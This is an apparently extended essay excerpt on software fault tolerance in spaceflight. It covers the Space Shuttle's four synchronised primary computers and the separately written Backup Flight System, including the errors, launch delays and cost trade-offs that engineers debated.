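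Leveson is the most sceptical about adding a second program. She argues that most accidents involving software happen when the software does what its designers intended, but that behaviour is unsafe. Redundancy does not help with such faults, and the extra complexity can cause failures. She cites a NASA study of an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, in which every software problem during flight tests came from the part that managed the redundancy. She prefers simple protections in the program itself. The SRI could have used ordinary range checks and a format for error messages that the OBC could not interpret as flight data.

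Leveson's argument applies to the alignment requirement, the missing trajectory and the shutdown rule, all of which a second team would have inherited. It applies less well to the BH conversion, because that choice was open to the programmers. Leveson also cites Ariane 5 as a case where different versions failed on the same unusual input, and reports that experiments have disproved the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Flight 501 is not evidence that different versions fail together, because its two SRIs ran the same program.

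## The Shuttle's four identical computers and its separately written backup

Ariane 5 never flew a second SRI program, but the Space Shuttle carried a second flight program, the BFS. It ran on a fifth computer, alongside the four that ran copies of PASS.

The Shuttle's crew could not steer without a working program. Tomayko (1988) explains in *Computers in Spaceflight*, a history written for NASA, that pilots of conventional aircraft moved the control surfaces through cables and mechanical linkages, whereas the Shuttle had only electrical connections that ran through the computers. When a pilot moved the stick, a computer read the movement and calculated the commands to send to the hydraulics.

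### How four computers worked as one

Cox (2007), in *Shuttle Architecture and Identical Inputs*, states the premise behind PASS. If identical computers get the same inputs and run the same instructions in the same order, their outputs will be the same, so a computer whose output differs must be faulty. The engineers had to make sure that the inputs and the order were the same.

The Shuttle's designers solved the input problem by giving every computer the data from every sensor. The Shuttle had three or four copies of its main flight sensors, each on a different databus. Each PASS computer controlled some of the databuses and requested readings from the sensors on them, and all four computers received each reply at the same moment. They then applied the same rule to choose among the redundant sensors' readings, such as taking the middle value.

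One computer might still receive a garbled message that reached the others intact. *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*, Spector and Gifford's interview with the IBM engineers who built PASS, explains how the system handled this. After each transfer the computers exchanged codes, and if any of them reported an error, all four discarded the data. After a second error in a row, they stopped using the sensor or connection responsible if at least two computers had detected the error, but if only one had, they dropped that computer from the group.

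Keeping the instructions in step was harder. According to Tomayko, the designers first thought they could run the computers separately and compare answers from time to time, but the computers' internal clocks ran at slightly different rates and the machines soon lost synchronization. Even a tiny difference in time can change what a program does. In *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981), Garman, then deputy chief of NASA's Spacecraft Software Division, gives the example of an instruction to fire an explosive charge on the first cycle after 3:00. If one computer's clock shows just past 3:00 and another's shows just before, the first fires at once and the second waits for the next cycle. Garman explains that PASS avoided this by using the start time of the next task in its schedule as the current time, instead of reading the clocks. That start time was the same in all four computers.

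Draper Laboratory, which had worked on the Apollo flight software, suggested the main remedy. At certain places in the program, called synchronisation points, each computer stopped and waited for the others. The engineers put these points wherever the program took in data, sent out a command or changed from one task to another. At each point the following happened:

1. The computer sent a three-bit code to the others. For example, 010 meant that a data transfer had finished without error, and 011 meant that it had finished with one.
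2. It waited up to 4 milliseconds for the others to send the same code.
3. If all the codes arrived and matched, the computers continued together.
4. If one computer sent a different code or was late, the others treated it as failed and ignored it from then on.

According to Carlow's *Architecture of the Space Shuttle Primary Avionics Software System*, the four computers synchronized about 350 times a second. IBM's engineers told Spector and Gifford that this kept the machines within 150 millionths of a second of each other. Tomayko says it took up 5 or 6 per cent of each computer's processing capacity.

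Two computers can reach the same point in the program with different answers, so the computers also compared results. Each computer made a "sumword", usually 64 bits long, from the last digits of its latest commands to the engines, rudder and other equipment. The computers exchanged sumwords 6.25 times a second, and three mismatches in a row marked a computer as failed. *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, 1976) describes an earlier version of the design that needed only two. Each computer that found the mismatches then voted against the faulty one, and two votes turned on a warning for the crew.

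Three mismatches took between a third and half of a second to build up. IBM's engineers estimated that in the most delicate parts of a flight, the Shuttle would start to go out of control after about 0.4 seconds of wrong commands, so they did not rely on the computers to stop a faulty machine in time. Each control surface was moved by a hydraulic actuator with four inputs, one for each computer. All four pushed on the same steel bar, so three correct commands overpowered a wrong one. If one input kept pushing against the others, the actuator bypassed it.

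The computers could not switch each other off. A failed computer kept sending commands, which the actuators overrode, until the crew cut its power. According to Tomayko, the computers were designed this way because a software error common to all of them might otherwise shut down the whole set. Sklaroff describes an option that let a computer with two votes against it stop transmitting by itself if the crew had enabled it. Ariane 5's SRIs, by contrast, shut themselves down.

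The arrangement tolerated a fault on the first free flight of the landing tests, in which a Boeing 747 carried the test orbiter Enterprise into the air and released it. According to NASA's report on the tests, computer 2 lost synchronisation as the two craft separated. IBM's engineers traced this to a cracked solder joint that opened and closed under the acceleration, introducing 12 errors among good data. After about 0.4 seconds, or ten steering cycles, the other computers dropped computer 2 from the group. The crew switched it off and landed safely using the other three.

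IBM's engineers had rejected two other designs. In one, a single master computer would have flown the Shuttle, with the others on standby. This would have needed an automatic switch that worked within 0.4 seconds, and the engineers worried that a faulty computer might trigger the switch and take control.

In the other, each computer would have used its own sensors and steered independently. Suppose that shortly before the engines shut down, one computer calculates an altitude of 100.5 miles and another calculates 99.5. Because of this small difference, one may command the nose up and the other down, and the two commands cancel. Four separately written programs would have had a similar problem, even with the same sensor data. Two correct programs can differ in the last digits because they do the arithmetic in a different order, and the sumword test, which requires an exact match, would treat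 that as a fault.

### Why four, and what their agreement could not show

NASA wanted the Shuttle's systems to "fail operational, fail safe", meaning that the mission could continue as normal after one failure in a system, and the crew could still return safely after a second. Garman explains that this took four computers because a vote needs three members, and three had to be left after the first failure.

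After a second failure, the two remaining computers could no longer vote, so each had to test itself. Sklaroff calculated how good the tests had to be for the second computer to be worth keeping. If each computer has a small probability *q* of failing before landing, the probability that one of the two fails is about 2*q*. If the tests find and remove the faulty one with probability *c*, the probability of losing control is about 2*q*(1 − *c*). With a single computer the risk is *q*, so two are safer only if the tests catch more than half of all failures. The tests Sklaroff considered acceptable in flight covered 88.7 per cent of the central processor's critical hardware. If they had covered the rest of the computer equally well, the pair would have had less than a quarter of the risk of a single machine.

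NASA first wanted the mission to continue normally after two failures, which would have taken five voting computers. It relaxed this requirement to save money and time, but the design already included a fifth computer.

Tomayko reports that engineers expected computer system failures to cause three losses per million flights in aircraft steered by three computers. With four computers, they expected four losses per billion flights, a rate about 750 times lower. But a software error that disabled all four computers once in a million flights would be 250 times as likely to destroy the aircraft as the hardware failures in that projection.

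None of the checks in PASS could reveal such an error, because four copies of a wrong formula would produce matching codes and sumwords, and the four inputs at each actuator would push in the same wrong direction.

Synchronisation may even have made some design faults more dangerous. Identical computers can sometimes survive a hard-to-reproduce fault because their internal states differ slightly, but PASS's engineers worked hard to remove those differences.

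IBM's engineers could not remove every way for the four computers to diverge. An urgent task might interrupt one computer just before it updated a shared number and another just after, leaving the two with different values. The engineers analysed thousands of these numbers to show that each was safe. If they had missed one, the computers might have split two against two, which a vote cannot resolve. The crew were instructed to switch to the Backup Flight System (BFS) if this happened, but as of 1984 the engineers had never seen such a split.

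### How the backup came about

At first the fifth computer managed other systems and had no part in steering the Shuttle, and the crew could fly without it. NASA then asked a panel of experts to review its plans for the landing tests. According to Chevers, the panel concluded that flying without a backup flight control system was an unnecessary risk. The panel was worried about the complicated synchronisation of the four computers and the lack of any direct manual control. Apollo had also flown with a digital computer, but its crews had a separate analogue control system and could bypass all the electronics to fire the thrusters directly.

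Garman writes that the project decided in 1976 to put a different program in the fifth computer. NASA required that the backup not make the primary system less reliable and not add much to the crew's training.

Humphrey and Price, in *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System*, list the three options that NASA considered:

- **More redundancy inside PASS:** NASA did not pursue this because it believed that PASS's designers were already taking every practical measure.
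- **A complete second version of PASS:** Programmers with no contact with the PASS team would have written it. NASA considered this too expensive, and much of the work would have duplicated functions that a backup did not need.
- **A reduced program by "semi-isolated" programmers:** NASA chose this because it gave extra protection and fitted the budget and schedule.

"Semi-isolated" meant that the two contractors worked in different places. IBM wrote PASS in Houston, and Rockwell International, which built the Shuttle orbiter, was responsible for the BFS in Downey, California. NASA also managed the two contracts through different departments.

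The first BFS was very simple, with about 12,000 words of code (a word is 32 bits of memory), only about half of which dealt with flight control. Chevers recalls that it was originally meant only to steady the vehicle long enough for the crew to bail out. Fewer than 50 people at Rockwell and NASA worked on it, and they tested it in hundreds of simulated flights. Chevers writes that Rockwell had the contract for this version, while Humphrey and Price credit Draper with designing and developing it. Both could be true if Draper did the programming for Rockwell.

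For orbital flights, the backup had to navigate and guide as well as steer, because an aborted launch might take the Shuttle once around the Earth before it could land. The developers started almost from scratch, about two years behind PASS, and the BFS grew to nearly 100,000 words.

PASS had more than 400,000 words on the first orbital flight. Humphrey and Price estimate that testing every combination of its branches would have taken more than 10,000 years on the fastest computers of the time.

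The BFS was therefore about a quarter of PASS's size, but this exaggerates how much the developers left out. A Shuttle computer could hold only about 106,000 words at once, so the crew loaded PASS in parts. The part for re-entry was 101,100 words according to Carlow, and the part for ascent was 105,200 according to Tomayko. The BFS handled both phases in a single load about the same size as either part. It left out most of the work done in orbit. *Data Processing*, a chapter of NASA's book on the Shuttle's avionics, explains that the BFS generally used only the simplest mode of the functions it kept.

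### What the two programs shared

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes PASS and the BFS as "essentially independent". This is a fair description of the code, but a less accurate one of what the programmers started from and the hardware that ran their programs.

| | PASS | BFS | Different or shared |
|---|---|---|---|
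| Main contractor | IBM | Rockwell, with Draper and Intermetrics | Different |
| Operating system | IBM's | Rockwell's | Different |
| Scheduling of tasks | By priority | In fixed time slots | Different |
| Scope | The whole mission, in several loads | Ascent, re-entry and limited control in orbit, in one load | Different |
| Requirements | NASA's full set | A subset of the same set | Shared |
| Language and compiler | HAL/S, from Intermetrics | HAL/S, from Intermetrics | Shared |
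| Computer | IBM AP-101 | IBM AP-101 | Shared |
| Sensor data before a takeover | Requests the data | Listens to the data PASS requests | Shared |

The two operating systems differed in how they divided the computer's time. PASS gave the processor to the most important task that was ready to run and, when overloaded, delayed or skipped less important ones. The BFS gave every task a fixed share of each cycle. A mistake in how PASS handled interruptions was therefore unlikely to exist in the same form in the BFS.

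This difference was partly unplanned. Tomayko recounts that Rockwell argued from 1973 to 1975 for fixed time slots in PASS. NASA preferred a priority system, and Rockwell then used fixed time slots in the BFS.

Among the shared items, the requirements were the most serious weakness, as they would have been for a second SRI program on Ariane 5.

The IBM and Rockwell teams were also less separate than they appear, because Rockwell, which was responsible for the BFS, also influenced the design of PASS. According to Tomayko, Rockwell wrote the detailed requirements from which IBM programmed PASS, and one IBM engineer complained that they went much too far in prescribing how to do the job.

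Draper and Intermetrics also contributed to both PASS and the BFS. Draper wrote early versions of PASS's detailed requirements and suggested its synchronisation points, then programmed guidance, navigation and control for the BFS. Intermetrics, which former Draper employees had founded, made the HAL/S compiler and wrote the part of the BFS that managed the Shuttle's systems and the sequence of flight events. The National Research Council reports that by 1993 Intermetrics was also the contractor for independent checks of both programs.

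These connections are coupling factors of the kind Rausand advises engineers to look for, though they do not prove that any mistake passed into both programs. A list of the main contractors would not show them.

Even if both teams had written correct code, the compiler, which translates a programmer's text into instructions for the machine, could have introduced a fault. Tomayko reports that in June 1983, a few days before a launch, an IBM employee found a bug in the latest version of the compiler. Engineers had already used that version on more than 200 parts of the flight software, and they had to check them all.

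IBM's engineers told Spector and Gifford that the same compiler error was very unlikely to affect both programs at once, because their code was different. This argument is good for compiler errors that only unusual code would trigger, but weaker for errors in common operations. The engineers recalled a compiler error that made some matrix calculations fail under certain conditions, and two navigation programs in the same language might well use the same matrix operations. The engineers also tested the compiler indirectly each time they tested a change to PASS in their simulator.

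The backup ran on the same model of computer as the primary system by choice. IBM's engineers said that it could have used another manufacturer's machine, but that this was unnecessary and would have reduced flexibility, since any of the five identical machines could run the BFS. The engineers had not encountered a design fault in this computer in ten years of using it. That is reassuring, though IBM made the computers and had an interest in presenting them as reliable.

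### The barriers between PASS and the BFS

The BFS had to follow the flight closely enough to take over at any moment, but a connection between two programs can carry faults between them. Humphrey and Price describe how the designers limited this risk.

PASS accepted no software-generated data from the BFS, so a wrong result in the backup could not reach the primary computers. The BFS accepted only the PASS data it needed to keep track of the flight. It received copies of these data from the separate PASS computers, voted among them and then checked whether the result was reasonable.

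The vote protected the BFS against one broken PASS computer, but not against an error in the PASS software. Only the reasonableness check could catch such an error, and it would miss a wrong value that looked plausible.

The BFS also checked that PASS requested data from each sensor at the expected time. If a request came at any other time, the BFS stopped reading data from that group of databuses. PASS originally ran its tasks at irregular times, so the engineers had to change it to make its requests predictable. Garman notes that they did not convert quite every task, which contributed to the delay of the first orbital launch.

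Despite these precautions, the BFS depended on PASS to fetch its sensor data until the crew switched over. If PASS stopped requesting readings, the BFS received none and could only estimate where the Shuttle was. IBM's engineers estimated that the crew would then have about 10 seconds to switch. If PASS instead swung the engines fully to one side when the air pressure on the vehicle was greatest, the crew would have had only 0.4 seconds.

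The crew switched to the BFS by pressing a red button on either pilot's hand controller. Separate electronics then transferred the databuses from the four PASS computers to the fifth. The BFS collected fresh data from the Shuttle's equipment so that its first commands would not jolt the controls. It also checked whether PASS had completed critical steps, such as separating the boosters, and repeated the whole sequence of commands for any step that was incomplete.

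The BFS was a hot standby with no vote, so it could not overrule PASS. The crew had to judge whether PASS had failed from the Shuttle's behaviour, the warnings on their screens or a series of computer failures. They could also display the BFS's data on one screen and compare it with PASS's data.

The designers left this decision to people because they distrusted automatic switching. Draper proposed an automatic backup in 1971, but according to Tomayko, the planners later dropped the idea because a software fault might trigger the switch when nothing was wrong.

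Pressing the button was a serious step because the crew could not switch back to PASS during ascent or landing. Garman writes that when the situation was unclear, the crew would normally stay with PASS. The plan was to reload PASS and return to it once the Shuttle reached a stable orbit.

### A test in which both programs were wrong

A program can run separately from another in flight and still have depended on it during development. The BFS team reused PASS's test data, a practice it called "piggyback", and was working this way when the two programs agreed on a wrong result in the test case described earlier.

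Chevers does not explain what the error was, but says the case shows the danger of not doing a completely independent analysis. If two correct programs share data that give the wrong weight for the Shuttle, for example, they will calculate the same wrong path. Comparing their results tests whether they treat the data in the same way, but does not check the data.

The team also had a practical reason for sharing data. During the first six months of one series of tests, the laboratories had as many as five or six versions of the basic flight data. Results sometimes differed so much that nobody could tell whether they came from the same program, and engineers wasted a lot of time explaining minor differences. Using the same data removed these false alarms, but it also meant that an error in the data could lead the programs to agree on a wrong result.

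The borrowed test cases were also weak because most began from conditions that PASS would meet in normal use, whereas the crew would switch to the BFS only after PASS had failed badly, when the Shuttle might already be far off course. The team therefore wrote about 100 "stress cases" and combined them into 37 test runs. The BFS passed all but a few, and Chevers attributes the failures to mistakes in procedure or misunderstandings of what the test required.

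### Why NASA kept a temporary backup

NASA first planned to use the BFS only for the landing tests, and later planned to keep it only until the end of the orbital test flights. It expected that experience would have shown PASS to be safe by then. Tomayko notes that some people at IBM and NASA expected the fifth computer to be removed from the Shuttle.

Near the end of the test flights, NASA looked at how often people were still reporting errors in PASS. According to Humphrey and Price, the number of reports rose and fell with the number of changes to the program, and when there were few changes, the reports tailed off gradually instead of stopping. This suggested that old errors were still hidden in the code and that new changes were adding more.

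NASA also expected to keep changing PASS for years, because each flight had different cargo and needs. Tomayko reports that programmers altered more than half of PASS's modules during the first 12 flights. A successful test flight was evidence about the version that flew, but the next crew would rely on a different version. NASA concluded that it would need the BFS for a long time.

The decision rested on the total number of reported errors rather than the number that would have disabled all four computers, the only kind the BFS was there to cover. Most reported errors in a large program are minor. But Orr (2015) later analyzed PASS errors that had put crews' lives at risk, so NASA was right to think that dangerous ones could remain.

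## What the Shuttle backup covered and what it cost

The BFS never took control in flight. NASA planned one trial, in which the backup would have fired the Shuttle's manoeuvring engines in orbit, but cancelled it. Chevers attributes this partly to a crowded flight plan and partly to confidence in the program. The evidence that the BFS could take over therefore comes from ground tests.

The Shuttle flew 135 times without a PASS failure that required the backup, but this is weak evidence that the backup was unnecessary. Even if PASS had failed on average once in 45 flights, the Shuttle would have had about a 5 per cent chance of completing 135 flights without a failure. Simulator sessions and the errors that engineers found in PASS are more informative.

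### The lockup of September 1981

In September 1981 the crew of STS-2, the second Shuttle flight, had extra time to train because a fuel spill had loosened some tiles and delayed the launch by about a month. Jack Clemons, who managed the development and verification of the flight software at IBM, describes one of their simulator sessions in *Excerpt from the Case Study of The Space Shuttle Primary Control System* (Gifford and Spector, 1984). The crew was practising an abort in which the Shuttle can neither return to the launch site nor reach orbit, and has to dump fuel and land in Spain. Just before the dump, all four PASS computers locked up and a large X appeared across the displays. "Our greatest fear had materialized," Clemons said, meaning a generic software error.

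Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, traces the lockup to the software that controlled the "interconnect", a set of valves that let propellant for the large manoeuvring engines feed the small steering jets. The software ran in several passes and used a number to select which part of the code to run next. When the sequence restarted before it had finished, nothing reset that number.

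Suppose, as an invented example, that the code has four parts and an interruption leaves the number at 4. A restart should set it back to 1, but the program skips this step and the number rises to 5. Nothing checks whether 5 is allowed, so the computer looks for the fifth address in a list of four and jumps to whatever address the next piece of memory holds.

In the simulator, PASS jumped into unrelated code. This altered the program status word, which holds the address of the next instruction and the settings for interrupts, the signals that make a processor break off its current task. The altered word indicated an arithmetic overflow and switched on an interrupt that PASS normally kept off. The operating system logged the overflow, restored the same status word and found the overflow again. All four computers repeated this cycle every 345 millionths of a second and ran nothing else.

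Clemons and Orr agree that the program failed to reset a number but differ on what interrupted the first run. Clemons recalled that the crew had stopped it. According to Orr, the error required the third main engine to fail between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second. That half-second window made the error very unlikely to occur in a real flight, although the flaw had been present on STS-1 five months earlier.

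Orr adds that the crew engaged the BFS after 10 seconds. Clemons does not mention the backup and says that in a real flight the Shuttle would probably have had difficulty landing. The two accounts are compatible, since Clemons was describing what happened to PASS. The margin was small, because IBM's engineers thought a crew would have roughly ten seconds if PASS stopped requesting sensor data. A successful switch did not guarantee a landing either, since Orr notes that after the loss of several engines, an abort was generally meant to keep the orbiter intact until the crew could bail out.

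IBM responded by looking for similar errors. Clemons's team had already seen three or four milder cases in which multi-pass code went wrong after a restart. Three recently graduated employees studied the reports and wrote seven questions for checking such code. In a trial, a random group of analysts and programmers used the questions to check a handful of modules. They found every known error but also raised several false alarms. The whole organisation then applied the questions to PASS and found 17 real errors, only one of them serious. If controllers had paused the countdown and not sent a particular signal when they resumed it, PASS would have lost safety checks on the solid rocket boosters during ascent. IBM corrected this error before STS-2.

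### Fifteen errors that could have cost a crew their lives

Orr tested PASS before the first Shuttle flight and later contributed analysis that led NASA to include PASS in its estimates of the Shuttle's risk. He describes 15 PASS errors that engineers found after STS-1 and that could have destroyed the vehicle, including the lockup. For each, he judges whether switching to the BFS would have helped.

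| Would the BFS have helped? | Errors in software that flew | Errors caught before flight |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Only under certain conditions or within a short time | 3 | 2 |
| No | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 8 |

One of the seven errors was aboard only for a launch attempt that ended on the pad, so six flew. In 1993 the National Research Council counted eight that flew, out of 16 errors of the highest severity reported since 1981. It agreed with Orr that none of them was triggered in flight.

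The BFS covered errors such as the lockup and another found in the simulator in October 1986. Each PASS computer kept two copies of a record showing which databuses it controlled. The copies were supposed to differ only after a hardware fault, so a computer that found a difference went into a waiting state. But if the crew reassigned databuses at the wrong moment, the software could update only one copy.

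In the simulation, engineers had deliberately broken the connections of one of three computers. When the crew reassigned that computer's databuses, the two healthy computers also stopped, and the BFS took over. As on Ariane 5, a rule designed for broken hardware disabled working computers because of a software error.

One error caught before flight had been in PASS since the software for STS-5. It was harmless for years because the settings for each mission kept PASS from running the faulty code. In March 1987 a crew was training with new settings for STS-28 when PASS's guidance failed during a simulated transatlantic abort. Orr judges that the BFS would have handled this failure too.

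**The BFS covered some errors only sometimes.** The most likely of the seven errors affected the unit that separated the boosters and the external fuel tank from the orbiter. PASS sent this unit a command to arm and then a command to fire. If two parts of the program ran in the same cycle, the gap between the commands changed. Orr puts the chance of this at 1 in 6. Engineers expected the hardware to tolerate the change until a test in August 1984 showed that it would not.

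The error had been aboard STS-41D in June, when the computers stopped the launch six seconds before lift-off. If the Shuttle had flown that day and the separation had failed, the crew would have had only four seconds to switch to the BFS before PASS cut power to the boosters, as its requirements specified. NASA delayed the next attempt to correct the software, and STS-41D flew safely on 30 August.

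Other cases depended on the crew noticing that something was wrong. Because of one error, caught in 1985, PASS would not have warned them if a manoeuvring engine failed during a propellant dump. Orr says the BFS would have worked if the crew had recognised the problem, but they would have had to notice that a warning was missing.

One error that the BFS did not cover also involved the interconnect, and it remained in the software from STS-1 until the Challenger accident in January 1986. PASS opened and closed the valves in one order for an ordinary abort and in another after a second engine failed. If the second engine failed during the first 1.5 seconds of the sequence, PASS could fire the steering jets while no propellant was reaching them. The jets would be lost, and they would still not have worked after the BFS took over.

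IBM's seven questions should have exposed this error in 1981. Orr thinks an analyst probably looked at the variable responsible and wrongly dismissed the problem because the requirements for moving between aborts were confusing. Both protections therefore missed the same error. IBM found it in March 1986 while reviewing an unrelated change.

Two of the errors caught before flight would have caused similar trouble with the jets' propellant. In one, programmers turned a fixed limit of 0.05 g into a setting that engineers could change for each mission. They were given a setting of 1.61, which is 0.05 g in feet per second squared, but the program treated it as 1.61 g. The limit was therefore about 32 times too high, and PASS would have kept firing the jets and feeding them through the interconnect after it should have stopped. IBM had inspected the code but released the change without testing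 it.

In the remaining case, PASS would have flown correctly but disabled the backup. Before launch, PASS sent the BFS a set of guidance values adjusted for that day's winds. For STS-8, it sent four of them in the wrong order. If the crew had switched to the BFS during ascent, its guidance would have failed. The PASS team had not tested how the BFS would use the data.

Orr says engineers found this error in March 1983, in the first tests of the two programs together for that flight, and that no mission flew with it. The National Research Council says the Shuttle did fly with it. Orr's account is probably better because it is more specific about when and how engineers found the error. The disagreement may also explain part of the difference between their totals.

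### What the tally can support

The BFS would clearly have helped with 6 of the 15 errors and might have helped with another 5. These fractions don't measure its chance of saving a crew, because the errors were not equally likely. Orr puts the booster-separation error at 1 in 6 and another of the seven at about 1 in 100,000, but the table counts each once. Most of his verdicts are also engineering judgements about events that nobody simulated with the BFS in control.

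The list may also leave out mistakes that PASS and the BFS shared, because Orr describes most of the flown errors as "PASS only". His tally is evidence of what the backup could do when PASS alone was wrong, but not of how often both programs were wrong.

Orr does not attribute any of the four errors that the BFS could not cover to a mistake in the BFS's own code. Three left the steering jets without propellant, and the fourth gave the backup bad data. Separate code does not help once the first program has damaged the equipment or corrupted the data that the second needs. The BFS was most useful when PASS stopped suddenly and visibly, leaving the Shuttle in a condition that another program could still control.

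### NASA's estimates of the software risk

NASA later used what it had learned from 30 years of Shuttle flights to estimate how likely a software error had been to kill the crew at different points in the programme. The estimated risk from flight software was 1 in 600 for STS-1 and 1 in 4,400 for STS-133, one of the last flights. Orr takes these figures from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011).

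The second figure is about seven times lower, but that comparison understates how much the software risk fell. The STS-1 estimate was the chance that a software error would destroy the Shuttle during ascent and the ejection seats would then fail to save the crew. The STS-133 estimate did not include ejection seats. If the seats on STS-1 would have saved the crew half the time (an invented figure), the chance of software destroying that Shuttle would have been 1 in 300, and the risk would have fallen nearly fifteenfold.

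NASA put the risk of losing the crew and vehicle from any cause at 1 in 12 for STS-1 and 1 in 90 for STS-133, so software accounted for about 2 per cent of the total each time. Both flights carried the BFS, so the two estimates cannot show how much higher the risk would have been without it.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's overall risk hardly improved during the first 25 flights and then fell in steps after major events such as the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Engineers discovered dangerous PASS errors in a similar pattern. They found two of Orr's seven during the first 24 flights and the other five in the pause after Challenger, when NASA and its contractors searched the software again.

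### The launch delay of 10 April 1981

The BFS affected the Shuttle programme before the first flight. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned launch of STS-1, controllers switched the computers to their launch programs. According to NASA's *40 Years Ago*, the four primary computers switched properly, but the backup could not communicate with two of them. Engineers returned all five computers to their previous mode and tried again, with the same result. NASA called off the launch just over three hours after the planned lift-off, when the two astronauts had been in the cockpit for almost six hours.

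The error was in PASS, although engineers first suspected the BFS because PASS had been running perfectly for almost 30 hours. Garman explains that when engineers turned on the first computer, PASS calculated a start time for its regular cycle of tasks. It chose a time slightly in the future to line up with the vehicle's telemetry, the data sent to the ground. It then compared this start time with the current time.

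PASS normally took the current time from its schedule of tasks. When the first computer started, the schedule should have been empty, and PASS would have read the clock instead. But about two years before the flight, programmers began using a shared routine to set up the data buses, and a delay in that routine put an entry in the schedule. The entry's time was close enough to the real time to do no harm. About a year before the flight, programmers lengthened the delay slightly to avoid overloading the processor elsewhere, which created a 1 in 67 chance of an error each time the first computer started.

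Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clock showed noon, PASS had calculated a start time 30 milliseconds after noon, and the schedule entry was for 35 milliseconds after noon. PASS would take 35 milliseconds after noon as the current time and treat the start as 5 milliseconds overdue. The operating system would then move the start to the next cycle, 40 milliseconds later.

On STS-1, this made almost every task in PASS and the BFS run one cycle late. The few PASS tasks that did not depend on the calculated start time still ran on time. One of them checked for commands from Mission Control, and its requests for data reached the data buses 40 milliseconds before the BFS expected them.

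The BFS's check on the timing of requests caused it to ignore two of the four groups of databuses that carried most of the flight sensors' data. Returning the computers to their previous mode did not fix this because PASS kept the timing error until someone restarted the computers completely.

Changes made for the BFS contributed to the delay. The few tasks that stayed on time were ones that engineers had not converted when they made PASS's requests predictable for the BFS. Leaving them unconverted would have been harmless without the timing error, and the timing error did not stop PASS from working. The combination delayed the launch because the BFS was there to detect it. Garman considers the mismatch between the two programs' designs one of the root causes of the delay.

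Chevers views the backup's role more favourably, pointing out that the BFS had correctly detected a fault in PASS. He also says that later analysis showed the mission could have flown safely with the error. The BFS would have ignored the badly timed data and corrected itself if the crew had switched to it. Both points are fair, but together they mean that the BFS stopped the launch over a harmless fault. NASA could not have known this that day because the analysis took several days.

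According to NASA's history, engineers solved the problem by updating the software. But Garman wrote four months after the flight that they restarted the computers on the Friday night and confirmed that the timing was correct. The Shuttle launched on the Sunday, and they worked out the exact cause about eight hours later. The same fault had apparently occurred in a laboratory about four months before the launch, but nobody had identified it. Few tests could have caught it, because most simulations saved time by starting from a stored state instead of turning on the computers.

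### The argument over net reliability

Garman accepted that the BFS made the Shuttle safer against a generic error in PASS. But he wrote in 1981 that people in the project still argued over whether the whole system was more reliable than it would have been if PASS had matured without a backup. The BFS might have made the system more complicated, or the PASS team might have relied on it too much. He added that almost everyone on that team felt much more comfortable having the BFS.

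Tomayko quotes a harsher judgment from Garman, that NASA "probably did more damage to the system as a whole" by adding the backup. Garman thought the backup had taken pressure off PASS's developers, who were no longer solely responsible for the crew's survival, and that fitting the two operating systems together had forced compromises in PASS. However, he acknowledged in 1981 that the changes had first made PASS more efficient, because regular timing let it combine many of its data requests.

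The disagreement is about the size of two quantities. The first is the risk the BFS removed, which is the probability of a PASS failure multiplied by the share of such failures from which the BFS could rescue the crew. The second is the risk it added by introducing new failures. As a hypothetical example, if PASS failed dangerously once in 1,000 flights and the BFS rescued the crew in half of those cases, it would remove a risk of 1 in 2,000. If connecting the two programs added a risk of 1 in 4,000, half of that benefit would disappear. Neither quantity is known for the real Shuttle.

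The backup added some risk of its own. The National Research Council wrote that the contractor that independently checked both programs had reported four errors of the highest severity in the connection between PASS and the BFS. Three could have destroyed the Shuttle if the crew had needed the backup during an aborted ascent. The fourth could have shut down all the main engines. The Council does not limit this error to flights that needed the BFS, so the backup may have endangered crews who would never have used it. The Council blamed the lack of a coordinated analysis of the whole system, since each contractor inspected its own software and relied on other contractors' descriptions of theirs.

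Garman's claim about pressure is harder to test. PASS's later record shows little sign that its team was complacent, but no PASS team worked without a backup, so there is no record to compare it with.

### Whether a better PASS would have been a better purchase

The choice to fund the BFS was partly about money, since NASA could have spent the same budget on PASS. Tomayko puts spending on Shuttle software at about $200 million, compared with a first estimate of $20 million, but this spending figure does not separate the two programs.

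Test time was also scarce before STS-1, and the BFS used hours that engineers could have spent looking for errors in PASS. The facilities that the PASS and BFS teams used to develop and check their programs could run only three single-computer tests at once, or one test of three computers together. Orr was allowed three hours each weekend for one PASS test that took 18 hours, so he needed six or seven weeks to complete it.

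Developing the BFS was also inefficient at first. NASA and Rockwell had decided not to build a software development facility for it at Rockwell, which made sense for the small program used in the landing tests but not for the much larger one needed in orbit. Three organisations then wrote separate parts. Draper had to guess how Rockwell's operating system would behave, and Intermetrics could not fully test its sequences until Draper had written the navigation and guidance software they depended on. Chevers describes the program early in its testing as "a virtual basket case" and concludes that nobody should attempt a program of nearly 100,000 words without development facilities in place.

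PASS's error record is the best evidence that more work on one program could reduce dangerous errors. Engineers found 2,764 errors in PASS before STS-1. Orr estimates that about 55 of them could have destroyed the Shuttle, based on a later finding that about 1 in 50 errors in the ascent and re-entry software was that serious. Engineers found the 15 errors on his list after the first flight. He reports no dangerous error in flown software that was found after flights resumed in September 1988, although the Shuttle flew until 2011.

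According to the National Academies, IBM achieved this improvement by removing each fault it found, identifying the cause, correcting the procedural weakness that had let the fault through, and searching the program for similar faults. By 1993, according to the National Research Council, IBM's checks were finding about 80 per cent of errors before it built a new version of PASS and 98 per cent before it released one.

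Removing an error also protects a crew when a backup cannot. The search after Challenger found five of the dangerous errors that had flown. Orr judges that the BFS would have worked for two, might have worked for another two, and would have been useless for the interconnect error. Correcting PASS dealt with all five without relying on the crew to recognise a failure and press a button in time.

But three of the five had been in PASS since before STS-1, and years of testing had missed them. Money spent on PASS could protect a crew only from errors that engineers found before the flight. PASS still contained more than 300 undiscovered errors of all kinds when Challenger was lost, so NASA had good reason to want protection against errors it did not know about. The National Research Council found that the contractors gave too little attention in their inspections to unusual combinations of events,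 where most of the dangerous errors on Orr's list occurred.

The case for spending the money on PASS alone is therefore stronger for the later years than for the early ones. By the 1990s, the search for errors after Challenger had removed several dangerous ones, and new computers had made much more testing possible. PASS first flew in space in 1981, and five months later an error disabled all four of its computers in a simulator session. The BFS took test time that PASS needed, but it was the only protection aboard against that error.

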